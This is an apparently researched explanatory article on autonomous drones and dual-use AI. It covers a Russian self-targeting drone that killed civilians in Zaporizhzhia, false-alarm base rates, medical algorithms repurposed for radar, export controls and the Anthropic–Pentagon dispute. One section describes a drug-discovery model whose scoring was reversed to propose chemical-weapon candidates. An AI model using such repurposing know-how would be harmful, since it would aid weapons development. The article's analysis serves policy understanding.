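On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, flying in a group of about six, approached a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their wounds.

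The New York Times reported on 24 August that software had been steering the drone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the evidence came from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this strike and others on the city. None of the drones in the group was sending radio signals, and the wrecks had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas. These signs first led Ukrainian air-defence commanders to suspect autonomy, according to ZN.ua, and the later investigation confirmed it.

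DroneXL points out that a missing antenna would not prove that the drone selected its own targets, because a drone can fly to programmed coordinates with decades-old technology. It adds that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but this is slightly overstated, since a drone could use the computer just to navigate by camera. The best evidence is therefore the unencrypted code. Ukrainian officials said it showed the kinds of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack. These included propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

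Investigators think people programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station and that, once it was close, the software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. According to Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, the drone's makers programmed it in advance and used simulations to teach it which objects to look for.

Some of this remains uncertain, partly because every official who examined the wreckage belongs to one side of the war. Reporters saw two of the recovered drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The software's list of object classes shows what it could look for, but not what it detected in its last seconds. The drone crashed on the way, so investigators have to infer which target it finally selected.

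It is also debatable how much of the targeting the software did. People chose a civilian petrol station and sent an armed drone there, and the software then apparently selected one object within it. That would probably meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, although someone could argue that the software only refined the aim. Either way, the programmers are no less responsible for attacking the station. The mistake that killed these three people was also a navigation error, which a perfect detector of propane tanks would not have prevented, and nobody could have called the drone off without a radio link.

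Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst who wrote its study of Ukrainian drones, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) called it the first deaths from any AI-operated equipment. This broader claim is doubtful, because Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, cites a New Scientist report that Ukrainian drones may have killed people on the battlefield about two years earlier, after finding their targets without human help. The drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who supplied the technology, said it was a test that never went into wider use, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026).

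The flight was part of a series of experiments. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing self-targeting Molniyas on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, after several months of similar tests with the V2U. DroneXL reports that the tests have concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that local air-defence officials don't know why. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on petrol stations and four deaths in the 24 days to 27 July, but that count doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, where nobody has reported any deaths.

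### Why most alarms can be false

When real targets are rare, most of the objects that even a good detector flags can be false alarms. A drone might fly over a town and examine 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. If its detector finds 95 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it will flag about 29 objects, and about 20 of them will not be military.

On average, the detector will flag 9.5 of the 10 military objects and 2 per cent of the 990 others, or 19.8. About a third of these 29.3 alarms will be correct. If the drone attacked whatever its detector flagged, about two out of three attacks would hit something that was not military.

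Now suppose the same detector examines 1,000 objects at the front, where half are military. It flags 475 of the 500 military objects and 10 of the 500 others, so about 98 per cent of the alarms are right. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of military objects among everything the detector examines.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of military objects that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

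share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates even if *f* is low. For nine out of ten alarms in the town to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. They could get closer by raising the confidence threshold, but then the drone would miss more real targets.

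A single accuracy figure can therefore be nearly meaningless. CSIS gives Zvook's false positive rate as 1.6 per cent. If this means that 1.6 per cent of its alarms are wrong, the network is very reliable, but if it means that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, a busy road could produce false warnings all day. People can at least check Zvook's alerts, since Ukrainian forces mostly respond to them by switching on a radar.

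Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that an attacker with enough cheap drones can tolerate an error rate of 25 per cent. That may be true of missed targets, where the attacker loses only a drone. But when the software raises a false alarm, the harm falls on people near the wrongly chosen object. An attacker who doesn't care about them has little reason to wait for a better detector.

### When conditions change

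Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The town and the front are an example of its simplest form, in which only the mix of objects changes. If the army tests its detector on a range where half the objects are tanks, it will find that 98 per cent of the objects labelled as tanks are tanks. It may expect the same over a town, where the true figure is a third.

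Usually the objects also look different, which worsens the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose camouflage cuts the share of the town's military objects that the software detects to 60 per cent, and unfamiliar farm machinery raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. Then only about one alarm in nine is right.

| Invented case, 1,000 objects | Military objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
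|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| Town | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Town, with unfamiliar appearances | 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 11% |

The Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were driving past. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine in 2022, most of that traffic stopped and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which the angle, the resolution and the size of the objects all varied, and had to build new sets of labelled images.

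It also keeps a set of test pictures that are never used for training. For a model that detects a particular tank, these include the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone netting. Testing on them shows whether the model has merely memorised its training pictures. It can't show how the model will handle a disguise that nobody has thought to photograph, and both armies use decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS found that target recognition works well in controlled settings but becomes less precise in combat, which is one reason developers retrain their models so often.

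A detector trained in simulation, as Kushnikov believes the Molniya's was, also has to work on real scenes, which differ from rendered ones. How well the Russian software does this is unknown. A person who checks every alarm can make up for some of these weaknesses, but over the imaginary town they would have to reject 20 of 29 alarms, and automation bias does the most harm in this sort of work.

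### General-purpose models and the limits of a small drone

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, might avoid some of these mistakes. A narrow detector assigns labels from a fixed list, with no understanding of what is happening around the objects. A general-purpose model can take context into account, so it might work out that a row of vans outside a school is unlikely to be a convoy. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 analysis from the AI policy research institute GovAI, examines when such models could run on drones where the enemy is jamming communications.

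The paper concludes that AI models can't yet match human drone operators. Small models are fast enough but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can weigh context but haven't been shown to do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many tasks. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres a second, so it would travel 50 metres while a model spent three seconds assessing a scene.

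Size is a further obstacle. More capable models need more memory and computing power, and the chips that provide it are heavier, more expensive and use more electricity. Engineers outside the military face similar limits. *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which cost two billion dollars. Its central computer is less powerful than a smartphone because it must survive radiation, avoid overheating and leave electricity for everything else. A cheap drone doesn't face cosmic rays, but the battery capacity its computer uses reduces its range or the payload it can carry.

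Drone makers could run the large model in a data centre or on a vehicle and send it the drone's video. But the drone would then depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam or exploit, and makers put software on board largely to remove that dependence. GovAI therefore expects armies to combine the approaches. The most sophisticated autonomy would appear first on external computers and on a few large, expensive aircraft, while mass-produced drones would get simpler autonomy.

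GovAI estimates that it will be at least one to three years before a system as capable as today's best models fits on most drones. The estimate covers only whether the model would fit, and it assumes that current hardware limits and the trend towards more efficient models both continue. Speed and reliability in flight would also have to improve, and GovAI doesn't estimate when that might happen. For now, it advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* likewise finds that drones are becoming more autonomous but still need a good deal of pilot involvement.

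Leading American companies keep their models' parameters private and restrict military uses, so drone developers cannot fine-tune them on military data. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese. GovAI recommends that American companies consider giving vetted defence firms access to their models with fewer safeguards, but acknowledges valid safety concerns about speeding up the development of autonomous drones. It is hard to say whether this would be worthwhile, because a more capable model might make fewer false identifications but would also make it easier to send drones out without pilots.

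Armies can still use narrow detectors while these limits remain. GovAI expects them to field less robust systems, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces. The reported tests in Zaporizhzhia, however, involved lethal tasks in an area with civilians or friendly forces.

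## Medical algorithms and robots with possible military uses

Doctors need software that finds small, rare things in poor images, and some operate through robots that copy their hand movements from a distance. Armies could use both, but the civilian parts that investigators keep finding in Russian weapons come from hobby suppliers, camera makers and chip companies. Medicine mostly offers weapons makers methods, which cannot be traced through serial numbers in wreckage as parts can, so the evidence for transfers from medicine comes from patents, grants and published research.

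### From ultrasound to radar

A short trade notice, *Medical Imaging Analysis Technology Used in Radar Applications* (1998), describes work by BioComputer Research, a company in Georgia, and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which at the time analysed satellite and aerial pictures for the US government. They investigated whether algorithms that detect and identify cancer in ultrasound images of the prostate could also pick out features in radar images. The notice lists characterising land masses, detecting changes and recognising targets as applications. It announces a conference talk and gives no results. It is good evidence that a government agency tried the idea, but not that the idea worked or that anyone built it into a weapon.

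The two tasks are alike because their images are made in similar ways. An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the body and records the echoes, and a radar does much the same to a landscape with radio waves. A computer then turns the echoes into a grid of brightness values. Both kinds of image are grainy because echoes from many tiny reflectors add up in some places and cancel out in others. In both, the program has to find a patch that differs from its surroundings, such as a spot in a prostate scan whose brightness, texture or outline differs from the nearby tissue, or an object in a radar image that stands out from fields or trees. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Recognition* also treats recognition in radar images, including target recognition, as equivalent to recognition in ultrasonic and sonar images.

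Detecting military targets differs from detecting tumours because an enemy can hide targets under camouflage netting or set out inflatable decoys. Engineers would also have to adapt a tumour-detection program to objects of a different size against a different background, and then test it again.

A second case from the same period is better documented. Mehrdad Soumekh, an electrical engineer, wrote a doctoral dissertation in 1983 on forming ultrasound images that would reveal breast tumours early. These algorithms produce the image, whereas the prostate software searched a finished one. In the University at Buffalo's *Algorithms Used In Military Radar Systems Have Potential to Improve Medical Ultrasonic* (1999), Soumekh compares the problem to looking at the kerb from a fast-moving car. The car's motion makes the kerb look blurred, so a computer that models the motion can remove the blur.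 The same method works for a vehicle under trees or a small tumour in an organ.

The university patented the algorithms in 1992, and the US Department of Defense began working with Soumekh to apply them to radar that penetrates foliage. The Air Force, the Navy and defence contractors paid for the later work. Soumekh still expected the algorithms to do the most good in medicine, but said the military had been more willing than the medical-imaging community to adopt them. The underlying theory came from optics, and medicine was an early application of it.

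The university's claims that the algorithms were used in combat are weaker. In April 1999, when Yugoslavia was in the news, it wrote that NATO planes were "likely" using them there. It also said they had been used in the Gulf War, but that war ended in February 1991, before the defence work on foliage-penetrating radar began.

### From missiles to mammograms

Most of the well-known transfers in image analysis went the other way, from military to medical use. In early 1994 Susan Blumenthal, a senior US health official, suggested that the intelligence agencies investigate whether their missile-detection algorithms could help find breast cancer. According to the CIA's *How missile detection technology helps fight breast cancer*, the agencies already had programs that compared aerial pictures to identify new roads or missile sites. A computer can compare mammograms (breast X-rays) in the same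 way, by aligning two taken at different times and subtracting everything that matches, which leaves the changes.

Fortune (2026) describes an algorithm from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. It used sharp edges and roads to locate objects partly hidden by trees. Specks of calcium in a mammogram are much more likely to be cancerous if they lie along a milk duct, and the software detected ducts much as it detected dirt roads through a forest. Fortune reports that the algorithm reduced false positives, which lead to needless biopsies. Breast screening has the same base-rate problem as a drone over a town, because most women screened do not have cancer.

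After his wife's diagnosis, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) led a team that adapted battlefield software to look for breast lesions. The software might otherwise search for surface-to-air missiles, according to APL's *From the Battlefield to Breast Cancer Detection*.

These public cases are probably unrepresentative. An intelligence agency has much more reason to announce that its software helps cancer patients than that a hospital's software helps it find targets. Transfers from medicine into weapons may therefore be more common than the published record suggests, though nobody can say how much more.

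Open publication makes them even harder to trace. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, presented a network that outlines cells and nerve structures in microscope images, and put the code and trained networks online. One half of the network condenses the image to capture its context, and the other half restores the detail needed to draw exact boundaries. The network can learn from very few labelled images because training also uses altered copies of each one. This is useful in medicine, where an expert has to label the images, and would be just as useful to an army with only a handful of pictures of a new vehicle.

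Ten years later, *U-NetMN and SegNetMN* (2025) adapted U-Net to divide radar images into regions and reported accuracy above 98 per cent. This is a clear case of a medical method being applied to radar. The paper does not show that the method was used in a weapon, because dividing an image into regions is useful for mapping as well as for targeting. A weapons developer could have adapted U-Net in the same way without publishing the work.

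### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Drug companies train models to predict which molecules will be toxic, so that they can drop those candidates early. Some companies combine these models with software that proposes new molecules. Each proposal gains points for predicted medical benefit and loses points for predicted toxicity, and the software moves towards proposals that score well.

A Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that looks for treatments for rare diseases, to explain how someone might misuse this technology. The firm's scientists had never considered the question. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that they changed the scoring so that the software rewarded predicted toxicity, and that it produced 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were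 already known as chemical weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some validity.

It would be hard to build a useful safety model that nobody could reverse in this way, because a list of molecules ranked by toxicity identifies the most toxic ones as well as the least toxic.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remains a prediction. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers were uneasy about having run the program at all and decided not to narrow down the list, even by computer. They withheld details of their method when they published the work.

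Drug research shows how much can go wrong after the design stage. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) warn that a molecule may meet a model's criteria and still be physically impossible or too hard to make. They review cancer targets that have long resisted treatment and report that no AI-generated small molecule against a genuinely new target of this kind has yet reached the clinic. The comparison with weapons is imperfect because a drug, unlike a poison, also has to be safe for the patient. But drug companies have legal laboratories and plenty of money, while a weapons maker would have to do much of the same work in secret.

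Experts disagreed about how much the demonstration mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, things possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought new regulation could be premature without better evidence. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, said that software that could generate so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of lethal weapons.

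Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), of the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference, took a position closer to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* called the demonstration a wake-up call but pointed out that an attacker would find it easier to use an existing chemical weapon than to develop a new one. One of the colleagues, Cédric Invernizzi, had also co-written the demonstration paper. They added that a newly invented agent would still fall under the treaty ban, which covers toxic chemicals used as weapons whether or not they have been listed. They also noted that 3D printing had once caused similar fears at the conference, but that its capabilities had so far not developed as feared.

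The demonstration made it easier to find ideas for toxic molecules, but a shortage of ideas was probably never the main obstacle. Four years later, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report for the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, still said that drug-safety models can "in principle" be repurposed to identify harmful chemicals. But it raises the concern that public prediction tools reduce the training and resources a malicious user would need. It also recommends that the organisation explore its own AI tools to anticipate new threats and improve detection, so inspectors would also lose potentially useful tools if these models disappeared.

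### Withholding chemical data

Models learn about toxicity from data, so publishers of chemical data could try leaving out the most dangerous entries. Campbell, Herington and White (2026) tested this approach in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*. They used a harmless property, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in an oily liquid rather than in water, and treated the molecules with the highest values as secret. They trained models on censored versions of the data and checked how well the models ranked secret and ordinary molecules from outside the training data.

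Leaving out the secret molecules did not reliably work. When the omitted molecules made up a tenth or half of the data, the models still ranked them about as well as before. The models had learned from the remaining molecules how structure relates to the property, and they applied this relationship to the missing ones. Omission did work in a much simpler test that fitted a curve to points on a graph. The problem arises with neural networks, which can draw on many features at once.

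The researchers had more success when they kept the secret entries but deliberately distorted them. The results depended on how much of the data was secret. These are the losses in ranking accuracy at the strongest distortion they tried:

| Share of data treated as secret | Loss for secret molecules | Loss for ordinary molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 113% | 60% |

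A loss of 100 per cent means that the model's ranking was no better than chance, and a larger loss means it was slightly worse. Distortion at 10 per cent therefore hid the secret molecules completely and did little damage elsewhere, but at 90 per cent it removed most of the model's value for everyone.

Even the 10 per cent result looks less attractive for real toxicity data. Drug developers most need accurate warnings about extremely toxic molecules, and the distortion would make the model useless for those. Campbell and colleagues recognise that accurate toxicity models prevent accidental harm, and they call for weighing the trade-off carefully. They have not yet tried the approach on weapons-related data, little of which is public.

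Anyone who obtained enough of the genuine data could also weaken the protection by fine-tuning the model, which would restore much of its lost accuracy. The researchers aim to hinder individuals and small groups, and accept that a state could measure the properties again and build its own dataset.

### Surgical robots and remote surgery

Surgical robots developed partly from military research and partly from work in factories and nuclear laboratories. In 1951 Raymond Goertz of the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a remotely operated arm for handling radioactive material. *Robotic Surgery in Urology* treats this arm as a forerunner of remote surgery. In 1985 an industrial arm called PUMA (Programmable Universal Machine for Assembly) became the first robot to assist in a brain operation. It held a fixture near the patient's head, and the surgeon guided a biopsy probe through the fixture.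 According to *Leveraging 5G technology for robotic surgery and cancer care*, its developers had first checked the arm's accuracy on a chessboard and on watermelons.

The US military wanted remote surgery because wounded soldiers often bled to death before they reached a surgeon. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* attributes a third of the deaths among soldiers wounded in Vietnam to bleeding that timely treatment might have stopped. NASA wanted remote surgery for astronauts, who would be far from any hospital. *Robot-Assisted Surgery* reports that NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the development of remote surgical systems in the 1980s.

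The army's version would have put a mobile robot near the front so that a surgeon at a safe distance could temporarily repair damaged blood vessels. According to *Robotic surgery*, the military did not develop the idea further, but the idea led to the da Vinci system, a commercial hospital robot that appeared in 1999. *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19* reports that the military used remote surgery on battlefields and Navy ships in the 1990s and that many robotic operations took place at a military hospital in Germany. These military claims are hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that the first telesurgical operation took place on 7 September 2001, when Jacques Marescaux and his team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg.

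A surgical robot and an armed ground robot work similarly. In both, a camera sends pictures to an operator, who moves a control, and a computer turns the movement into motor commands. Delay is a problem for both, though the signal between New York and Strasbourg took only 155 milliseconds, far less than the lag that Ukrainian drone pilots can face. Surgical software can also track the tip of an instrument through a video, which is similar to tracking a truck. But factory robots and consumer drones use the same methods, and a weapons maker can get them more easily from those sources.

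The rest of a surgical robot is of little use in a weapon. It stands beside an operating table, moves its instruments over short distances and depends on good lighting and trained staff. Righetti and Boulanin rank surgical robots below drone flight software in risk, partly because of this lack of mobility.

They suggest that engineers compare such risks by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplying them. They do not score these two examples, but one could plausibly give the surgical robot 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a risk score of 2, and the flight software 3 for each, for a score of 9. These scores depend on judgement, but in this case experience supports the ranking, since Betaflight already flies attack drones in Ukraine, while a documented weapon based on a surgical robot is hard to find.

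### How much has reached weapons

The best-documented transfers from medicine are Soumekh's image-forming work and U-Net. The US military paid to adapt Soumekh's work for radar that finds hidden targets. Its use in combat is likely but unproven. U-Net moved from microscopes to radar, but no weapon is known to have come from it. The 1998 prostate software and the reversed drug-discovery model are weaker examples because researchers tried out a possible military or harmful use, and no one is known to have taken it further. A chemical weapon designed by a repurposed medical model, or an armed robot derived from a surgical one, is still conjecture.

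Medicine has contributed far less to known weapons than hobby drones and consumer electronics have. The transfers that did occur went through research contracts and free downloads, neither of which required shipping a medical device.

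## Attempts to limit the transfer to weapons

Export controls are the oldest means of keeping civilian technology out of foreign weapons. They work best on goods that are expensive, few in number and easy to recognise, so they work less well on cheap, common parts such as hobby motors and camera modules, or on free software. Companies, universities and diplomats have therefore also tried to restrict what customers may do with a product, what researchers publish, and what a finished weapon may do without human involvement.

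### Export controls

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Two years later a wider group of states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on one list of munitions and one of dual-use goods. The lists have no legal force in a member state until that state writes them into its law, and each member decides which sales to license. Members can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia can block the listing of parts that its drone makers buy.

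The dual-use list mostly defines goods by their performance. It covers a civilian drone built to fly out of its operator's sight if the drone can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if it can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. A small FPV quadcopter usually drains its battery in less than half an hour, so it falls outside the list. The list also exempts software that anyone may download and pass on freely, such as Betaflight and the Robot Operating System.

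The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 combines the Wassenaar list with lists for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology, and binds exporters in every member state. Exporters also need a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities warn that the goods may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it. These rules help when a buyer looks suspicious, but they do little when a wholesaler orders a thousand small motors and resells them, because the exporter may know nothing about the final customer.

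US rules reach further because they still apply to American goods after export. In 2023, officials set a performance limit for advanced AI chips. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) compares that limit with the computer in the V-Bat, an American military drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. The drone's specifications match those of Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX module. The paper gives the limit as 4,800 trillion operations a second, 48 times the module's 100 trillion.

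That overstates the gap. The 4,800 in the US rule is a score calculated by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. Nvidia's figure of 100 trillion is for 8-bit numbers, so the module would score at most 800, which is still only a sixth of the limit. The limit is meant for chips that train very large models in data centres, and a drone does not need such a chip. If officials lowered the limit enough to cover the module, it would also cover many ordinary gaming computers.

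Since 2022, the United States and its allies have banned the sale of most advanced electronics to Russia, including many ordinary chips, rather than relying on performance limits. Nvidia boards still reached Russian weapons through resellers.

China makes most of the world's small drones, so its export rules probably affect the supply of hobby parts more than any other country's. Since September 2023 its exporters have needed licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment. A year later the government banned the export of any civilian drone, even one not on its control list, but only when the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for military purposes. The effects look uneven. Ukrainian manufacturers had to make more parts at home, while investigators were still finding Chinese flight controllers in new Russian drones in 2026.

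Most of these failures result from the number of parts sold. A licensing officer can study the buyer of a jet engine, but not every buyer of parts that hobbyists order by the million. Controls can still cause delays and raise prices, since every reseller in a chain takes a cut. But they are unlikely to keep a determined state from getting boards that are sold to the public.

### Promises not to arm robots

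Companies can set conditions on goods that no export list covers. In October 2022 six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The companies said they did not object to the weapons that states already use to defend themselves.

Righetti and Boulanin write that a company can penalise a customer who breaks such terms by revoking access, refusing software updates, suing or blacklisting them. Unlike national law, these penalties work in any country, but their legal basis is weak. They also matter only to a customer who still needs the supplier, and the owner of a second-hand robot may not. The pledge by Open Robotics, which looked after the Robot Operating System, couldn't undo the system's military version because anyone may adapt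 the code.

Competitors can decline to sign. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes Foundation, a San Francisco company that builds armed humanoid robots. In May 2026 it released footage of one loading a mortar. It says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract and has tested its robots in Ukraine. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, sees no point in refusing to arm robots when China and Russia don't refuse. Ryan Gariepy, who founded Clearpath, thinks the technology isn't ready, and asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email.

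### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI supplier Anthropic tried to hold the US military to conditions of this kind. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this. The company refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

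Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could make operations fail. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that a government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how its army fights.

The prohibitions still allowed a good deal of military work. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces used Claude in operations against Iran hours after the Pentagon announced the ban on 27 February. The work included intelligence assessments and strike planning, which are not autonomous warfare if people make the decisions.

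Courts have since disagreed about the ban. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation.

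Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

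OpenAI signed a replacement deal with the Pentagon on the day of the announcement, and the executive who oversaw its robotics team resigned in protest days later. OpenAI's national security chief defended the deal by arguing that the Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, while autonomous weapons need to run their software on board. A drone under jamming does need onboard software, but GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on computers outside the drone, and planners choose many targets long before launch. Cloud access could support both remote autonomy and target selection.

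Duncan reports that in August OpenAI published principles that go somewhat further. The company would not let its technology be used to apply force unless there were "appropriate levels of human authorization" and people had set the limits within which the system operates. How restrictive this is depends on what counts as "appropriate". An operator who approves each target would presumably satisfy the principle, but so might a commander who sets an area and a list of target types in the morning and then lets the drones attack without further approval. The Pentagon's policy, which permits autonomous weapons, has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment".

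Congress could settle the matter by law. Senate Democrats tried to put limits into the annual defence bill, but the Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest of them. The committee's version would have the Pentagon "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems, while human commanders would remain responsible for the use of force.

### Scoring a release before publishing it

Contract terms can't stop someone who downloads a design without signing anything. Righetti and Boulanin therefore want robotics researchers to assess their work before publishing it. They oppose closing off research indiscriminately and treat openness as a matter of degree, from secret to freely available.

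Suppose a university laboratory has written software that lets a small drone search a collapsed building for survivors, finding its way by camera without satellite navigation or a radio link. An army whose drones face jamming would want the same ability. The laboratory could score each way of releasing the software on Righetti and Boulanin's three-point scales. The scores here are invented.

| Form of release | Likelihood of misuse | Severity | Product |
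|---|---|---|---|
| Paper that describes the method | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tested package with a manual, free to download | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Same package, only for identified users who state their purpose | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Same restriction, and the drone flies only at walking pace | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The paper alone scores low because a reader would still have to write and test the software. A score of 9 means that drastic action is needed, possibly not publishing at all, and a 4 means that some measures are needed to reduce the risk. The scheme is unclear about some other scores, since a 6 falls in both the medium and high bands, and a 3 is medium in the matrix but low in the key beneath it.

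The laboratory would lower the score from 9 to 6 by checking who its users are and what they want, as companies that make synthetic genes already do. The speed limit that brings the score down to 4 would work only if the laboratory withheld the source code, since anyone with the code could delete the limit. The laboratory could also release the package in stages and watch for misuse, or leave out sensitive details, as the drug-discovery researchers did. Each measure has drawbacks. For example, user checks might exclude a volunteer rescue team abroad that has no credentials the laboratory recognises. Righetti and Boulanin want people with different interests to weigh these drawbacks together, because developers, users and possible victims will see them differently.

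Their roadmap has four parts, and most of it requires no new law. Universities would teach dual-use risk within ordinary robotics courses, so the students who wrote the rescue software would have learned about the problem earlier. Funders, journals and conferences would ask for risk assessments and reward good ones. Professional societies would rank kinds of research by risk, and conferences and code repositories would then screen or restrict the riskiest. Researchers would also try to agree on uses to rule out altogether, and write these red lines into their licences. Righetti and Boulanin expect this to be difficult, because states have argued over autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014.

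They also propose keeping a record of real cases of misuse. This may be their most useful idea, because without such a record the likelihood score is little more than a guess. The scoring also leaves out how much difference a release would make. If three similar packages are already online, restricting a fourth would do little to prevent misuse.

### Guarding data instead of research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that most of what an autonomous weapon needs is already available online. A tracked robot can move, detect soldiers and fire on them using methods developed for self-driving cars and computer vision. Combining these methods takes real work, but many engineers could do it, and the code is free and runs on modest computers. Restrictions on research would therefore come too late to stop the weapons, and would still damage civilian science. They could even backfire. The United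 States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen early in the Cold War, and he went on to found China's rocket programme.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues believe developers lack good military data, so they recommend securing trained weapon models and their training data. They would regulate research explicitly about weapons, but not general-purpose chips or civilian AI models.

Ukraine's experience supports this only in part. Labelled pictures of military vehicles were a bottleneck for the Avengers team, but fine-tuning has reduced the number of pictures a developer needs, and an army at war films its enemy every day. Guarding data would probably hinder a militia or a state at peace more than it would hinder Russia. Models are also hard to guard once drones carry them over enemy territory, as the unencrypted Molniya computers showed.

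These proposals and those of Righetti and Boulanin all leave basic research open and accept limits on work that is close to a weapon. They disagree about mature civilian software such as the rescue package. Restricting it makes sense if that would delay a capable group by years, but very little sense if the delay would be only a few weeks. Nobody seems to have measured that delay for robotics.

### Who pays for computer-vision conferences

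Conferences would do much of the screening under Righetti and Boulanin's plan, and many conference sponsors do military business. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) traced 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found that 44 per cent had military or surveillance ties. Of the 469 sponsors, 136 (29 per cent) had military ties and another 70 had documented ties to surveillance only. About a third of the sponsors with military or surveillance ties did not advertise them.

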